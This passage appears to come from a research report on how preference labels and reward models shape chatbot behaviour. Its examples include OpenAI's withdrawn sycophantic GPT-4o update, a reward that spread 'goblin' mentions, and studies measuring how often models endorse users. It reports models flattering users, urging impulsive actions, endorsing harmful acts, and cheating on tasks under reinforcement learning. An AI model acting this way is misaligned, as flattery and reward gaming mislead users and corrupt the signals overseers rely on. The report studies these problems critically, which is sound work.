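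These results probably overstate how much annotators' backgrounds affect ordinary labels, because the researchers had asked for controversial topics. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people chose the preferable of two actions for each scenario, and demographic groups were similar in how often they chose actions that showed a given trait. Individuals can still disagree when group averages are similar. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 15,000 people in five countries chose among responses that expressed different values, and preferences varied widely within every country, so a developer can't capture that variety just by recruiting a few people from each country.

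### Getting more from each judgement

One way to need fewer labels is to collect them where the reward model is weakest. Liu and colleagues tested their current reward model on pairs that people had labelled, then searched the unchecked pool for pairs similar to the ones it got wrong or was unsure about. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice, the number of similar pairs they retrieved was

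$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5.\end{cases}$$

The team added eight new pairs for each wrong prediction, four for a correct prediction with low confidence ($p=0.6$), and one for a correct prediction with high confidence ($p=0.9$). Language models then labelled the new pairs, and the team repeated the process eight times. Their main experiments tested the whole procedure and several of its parts, but didn't compare this selection rule with choosing the same number of pairs at random, so it isn't clear how many labels the rule saved.

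To measure the effect of giving annotators better tools, the researchers had the same people label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set.

| What annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on what a good response needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

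The first gain could be noise, since reward models trained on the three sets before relabelling already differed by up to 0.6 points, but the last gain is too large to be noise. A person who sees only two responses may add very little to a reward model that is already good, and many preference datasets are collected this way.

The choice of responses matters too, because annotators can only prefer something they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that 21 language models' answers to everyday English prompts matched the values of only 41% of people and tended to be secular and individualistic. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking the model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Methods trained on the more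 varied sets learned people's differing preferences much better, even when those sets came from one model and the ordinary sets came from 21.

Researchers can also influence people to answer in a way that fits the formula used to interpret their answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used a driving game in which each move loses a point, a coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50. One clip might show a car making three moves away from the goal and picking up two coins, for a total of −1, while another shows three moves straight towards the goal, for −3. Someone who adds up the points prefers the first clip, but someone who judges decisions by regret prefers the second, because the detour leaves the car six moves further from the goal than the direct route does and loses four more points overall. A learning algorithm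 that assumes the wrong method of judging will misinterpret the choice.

Showing people the relevant totals, or training them to judge in a particular way, brought their choices close to the assumed formula. Showing the totals requires already knowing the reward, so only the training is practical of these two methods. In a follow-up, people had to apply their training in a new game, and one of the assumed formulas did not fit their choices there, possibly because the task was too tiring. Rewording the question cost almost nothing but had a clear effect only for some formulas in some settings. The researchers expect their methods to matter for language models mainly in long, multi-step tasks, because the formulas predict the same choice in a single exchange.

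### Labels from language models

The largest savings come from replacing annotators with language models. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 TikTok comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a synthetic comparison at about 1 cent for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries, including writing the conversation and both answers. So $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones on helpfulness.

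They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with DPO. At every matched budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data on helpfulness. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which results levelled off or declined. Results with human data kept improving, and at $13,000 they overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. Human data never caught up on summaries. Qwen's win rate against reference summaries fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human examples and took about 6,000 to recover. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally worked worse than using the better one alone.

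This is good evidence about what a small budget buys, but weaker evidence about label quality. A recent language model wrote the synthetic answers, while some of the human datasets contain older models' answers or Reddit comments. The policies imitated the preferred answers, so they may have gained as much from better writing as from better judgements. The win rates were also based on a language model's judgements. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, these matched the judgements of two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time.

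Liu and colleagues got a less favourable result for language models working alone. In the first round of their procedure, filtering new pairs with only language models raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. They had started from a good reward model, and its remaining mistakes may have been ones that language models also make. Alone, the language models agreed with human-verified labels on 75% of objective questions and 63% of subjective ones. Adding human curation raised agreement to 87% and 77%, and also showing the models similar examples that people had labelled raised it to 93% and 84%. People working without language models reached 81% and 76%. However, the comparison favours the combination, because the people who produced the verified labels also used language models.

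Cheaper labels still carry the annotating model's biases, and the lower price lets a developer spread those biases over far more training data. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language models acting as judges also chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did. A reward model trained on those judgements would learn to favour flattery more than people do.

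Asking the judge repeatedly won't correct this. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 votes on each pair, randomising the order of the answers, and 92% of the votes on helpfulness matched the majority. Randomising the order cancels a preference for whichever answer comes first. But the votes all come from one model with the same biases, so the arithmetic for independent annotators doesn't apply. If the model reliably prefers the wrong answer, the majority vote will be wrong too. Liu and colleagues combined several different models for this reason, which helps only where the models' biases differ.

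*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* adds that synthetic labels shift decisions away from the people who contribute data and toward the judging model and whoever writes its prompt. Better judging models may still reduce the need for human labels. Banerjee and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model as the judge and an 8-billion-parameter model as the writer, and they suspect that the quality of this synthetic data, rather than the budget, limited their results. Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models of 2025 on their whole collection, and they leave open whether such models could label preferences well without human help.

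## Evidence from deployed chatbots

A chatbot company gets some labels almost free, because users rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used such labels in training an update to its GPT-4o model and had to withdraw the update within days. A year later it explained why its models kept mentioning goblins. Its accounts of the two episodes show how flawed rewards can affect a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

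### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

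OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight on each reward affects the outcome. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Users hadn't rated the new responses the model wrote during training, so a network presumably had to predict their ratings, although OpenAI doesn't describe one.

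The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a second reward can weaken the first one's influence without altering it. Suppose the primary reward scores an agreeable answer 0.5 points below a frank one, and the reward from thumbs data scores it 1 point above. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs reward 0.1, the agreeable answer scores 0.35 points lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.1 points higher, so by the covariance theorem training makes agreeable answers more common instead of rarer.

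The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. It thinks user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory had a broad effect. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

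The update had generally done well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measures overlap with the reactions that the new reward was meant to increase, so if users overrate agreeable answers, the reward and the tests will both score those answers too highly.

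Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company trusted users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good.

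The *New York Times* reported a commercial motive for the release, according to the news site The Decoder. The favoured version, known internally as "HH", won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and return rates had become a key measure of success. The team in charge of the model's tone had warned that HH was too sycophantic. If the reporting is right, a better reward model might not have prevented the release, because managers chose between versions using a measure with a similar weakness.

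### Tracing the goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but that nobody found this especially alarming.

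Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time staff looked at where they occurred. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of the options, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

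times as high with Nerdy as without it. A word that had simply become fashionable online would have been spread more evenly. But this figure alone doesn't implicate training, since the instructions themselves invite odd language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare how its rewards scored reinforcement learning responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and responses to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how large the difference was.

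This comparison can't show whether the reward responded to the word "goblin" or to playful writing that happened to use it more, because it doesn't include rewrites that removed only the creature.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so it didn't explain the goblin mentions in other responses. OpenAI staff tracked the mentions during training, with and without those instructions, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions had tripled from 1% to 3% of Nerdy responses, they would have risen from, say, 0.1% to 0.3% of the others. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other responses.

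Later training could then reinforce a word that one reward has made common, because developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for supervised training, and the next model learns to imitate them. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and suspiciously many of "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and other creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, so the habit no longer depended on users choosing Nerdy. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5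 in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

An outside experiment supports the idea that a habit can spread beyond the setting in which a model learned it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to say "goblin" under one system prompt at a time, then tested them under others. Models trained under "You are a helpful assistant" said it almost everywhere, while models trained under some of the other prompts largely kept the habit to the prompt they were trained on. The researchers repeated this with three more habits and 15 prompts, training 120 models in all. Habits spread more widely when the training prompt produced internal values close to those of the model's default persona. The correlation between distance from the default and narrowness of spread was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

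These models learned by imitating examples, without a reward, so the experiment doesn't reproduce OpenAI's case. In a separate test with reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty that preserved a reference persona. The penalty cut the model's rate of cheating on its tasks from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

### A known bias and an unforeseen one

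OpenAI could have caught the sycophancy with existing methods. Researchers at Anthropic had published tests for it in 2023, and OpenAI had done its own research on related problems such as emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its launch process. No one had written a test for goblins, since there had been no reason to.

A method that doesn't need a list of suspected problems might have helped. But if ARGO had summarised the Nerdy reward as a preference for playful metaphors, the summary would have been accurate without revealing the references to goblins. Comparing word counts between versions is cruder but would have worked better here, provided someone looked at the unusual words. In the end, a researcher thought of the right words after coming across them in conversation.

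The sycophancy was also easier to see in a single answer, because one answer that encourages an impulsive decision can do harm by itself. A "little goblin" is a problem only when it is repeated across many answers, like the word "galactic" that appeared in all the stories. This helps explain why OpenAI recognised the sycophancy within three days of starting the release, whereas about four months passed between the first count of goblins and the withdrawal of the Nerdy personality.

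### What the company's accounts leave out

Both accounts describe real users and a finished product, which laboratory experiments with small policies can't do, but they are weaker evidence about causes. To isolate the effect of the thumbs data, OpenAI would have had to retrain GPT-4o without that reward and with everything else unchanged, and it reports no such run. The goblin investigation gives stronger evidence about the cause, because staff compared scores on the same tasks and followed the habit through training, but it also didn't include a second model trained without the Nerdy reward.

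OpenAI published neither reward, so outsiders can't examine them. It also hasn't said whether the Nerdy reward came from a network trained on human preferences or from a language model following written instructions. The goblins are therefore good evidence that a reward for style can have side effects, but they don't show that single-number reward models are especially prone to them.

The public also hears only about problems that a company notices and decides to explain. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance and that its release notes gave too little detail about the changes. In the goblin case, users found the instruction about creatures in Codex's published files. Gizmodo asked OpenAI about it on a Tuesday night and got no reply. OpenAI published its explanation the next day, apparently because so many people were talking about the goblins, according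 to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. Two incidents at one company are too few to establish how common such problems are.

### How often chatbots side with users

Independent researchers can measure how chatbots behave without waiting for companies to disclose anything. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports tests of 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. A language model judged whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do.

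| Prompts | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts about personal conflicts | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | not compared | 47% |

The article's headline figure, that AI endorses users' actions 49% more often than people do, is easy to misread. According to The Decoder's reading of the chart for the advice questions, the 11 models were 38 to 55 percentage *points* above the human rate of 39%, so on average they endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did.

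The zero for the Reddit posts arises because the researchers took only posts whose posters other users had judged to be in the wrong. A model that sides with half of these posters is still disagreeing with a clear human verdict in those cases. The rates also leave out answers that took no explicit side, so they describe only what models do when they take one. For the median model, the figure on advice is based on only 885 answers.

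The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who received approval became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Even so, they rated the replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it.

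People with these tastes would give more thumbs-up to agreeable answers, which OpenAI suspected its users had done. But the experiments compared only approval with disapproval, leaving out a neutral reply because participants tended to take neutrality as approval.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) made a different comparison, between an ordinary chatbot and one instructed to be more sycophantic, and found a different result. Its 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, some after talking to the ordinary chatbot and others after talking to the more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on the rating scales.

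The results are compatible if people prefer approval to criticism but don't want more approval than chatbots already give. The subject may matter too, since being told that you wronged a friend hurts more than advice to diversify your investments. In either case, user ratings would push a blunt model towards agreement more strongly than a model that already agrees often.

### Are newer models more sycophantic?

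Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All 102 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

Stanford researchers tested 50 widely cited quirks of language models by repeating the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, according to Gubailovsky (2026) in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*. Nearly half of the quirks had practically vanished, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with users.

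The two studies may have measured different things, since one counted arguments about economic decisions and the other reused prompts from earlier papers. The choice of test can reverse a ranking. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite one benchmark that ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of a group of models and another that ranked it the least.

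Real conversations help show whether findings from artificial prompts hold in ordinary use. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to the company (quoted in Willison, 2026). In relationship guidance, Anthropic measured half as much sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6, and it also found improvements in other areas. Developers can evidently reduce sycophancy between versions, although Anthropic was evaluating its own models here.

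Most outside tests, by contrast, use a model's API, the connection for software developers, rather than the consumer app. Klem and Peters tested both the API and the app with prompts from Reddit. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it validated the user, softened criticism or accepted the user's framing. They also counted cases where a model told both sides of a conflict that they were right.

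| Model | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app than through the API, so API tests may understate the sycophancy that the public encounters. DeepSeek's model was more sycophantic through the API because of its verdicts on conflicts. It told both sides that they were in the right in 82.3% of cases there, compared with 43.0% in the app. Some of the behaviour counted as sycophancy, such as softening criticism, can also be ordinary politeness.

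Apps can add their own system prompts, safety filters and memory, and Klem and Peters couldn't determine which of these caused the difference. The overall rate differed by up to 18 points between two ways of accessing nominally the same model, so a chatbot's sycophancy in use is an unreliable measure of what it learned from its reward.
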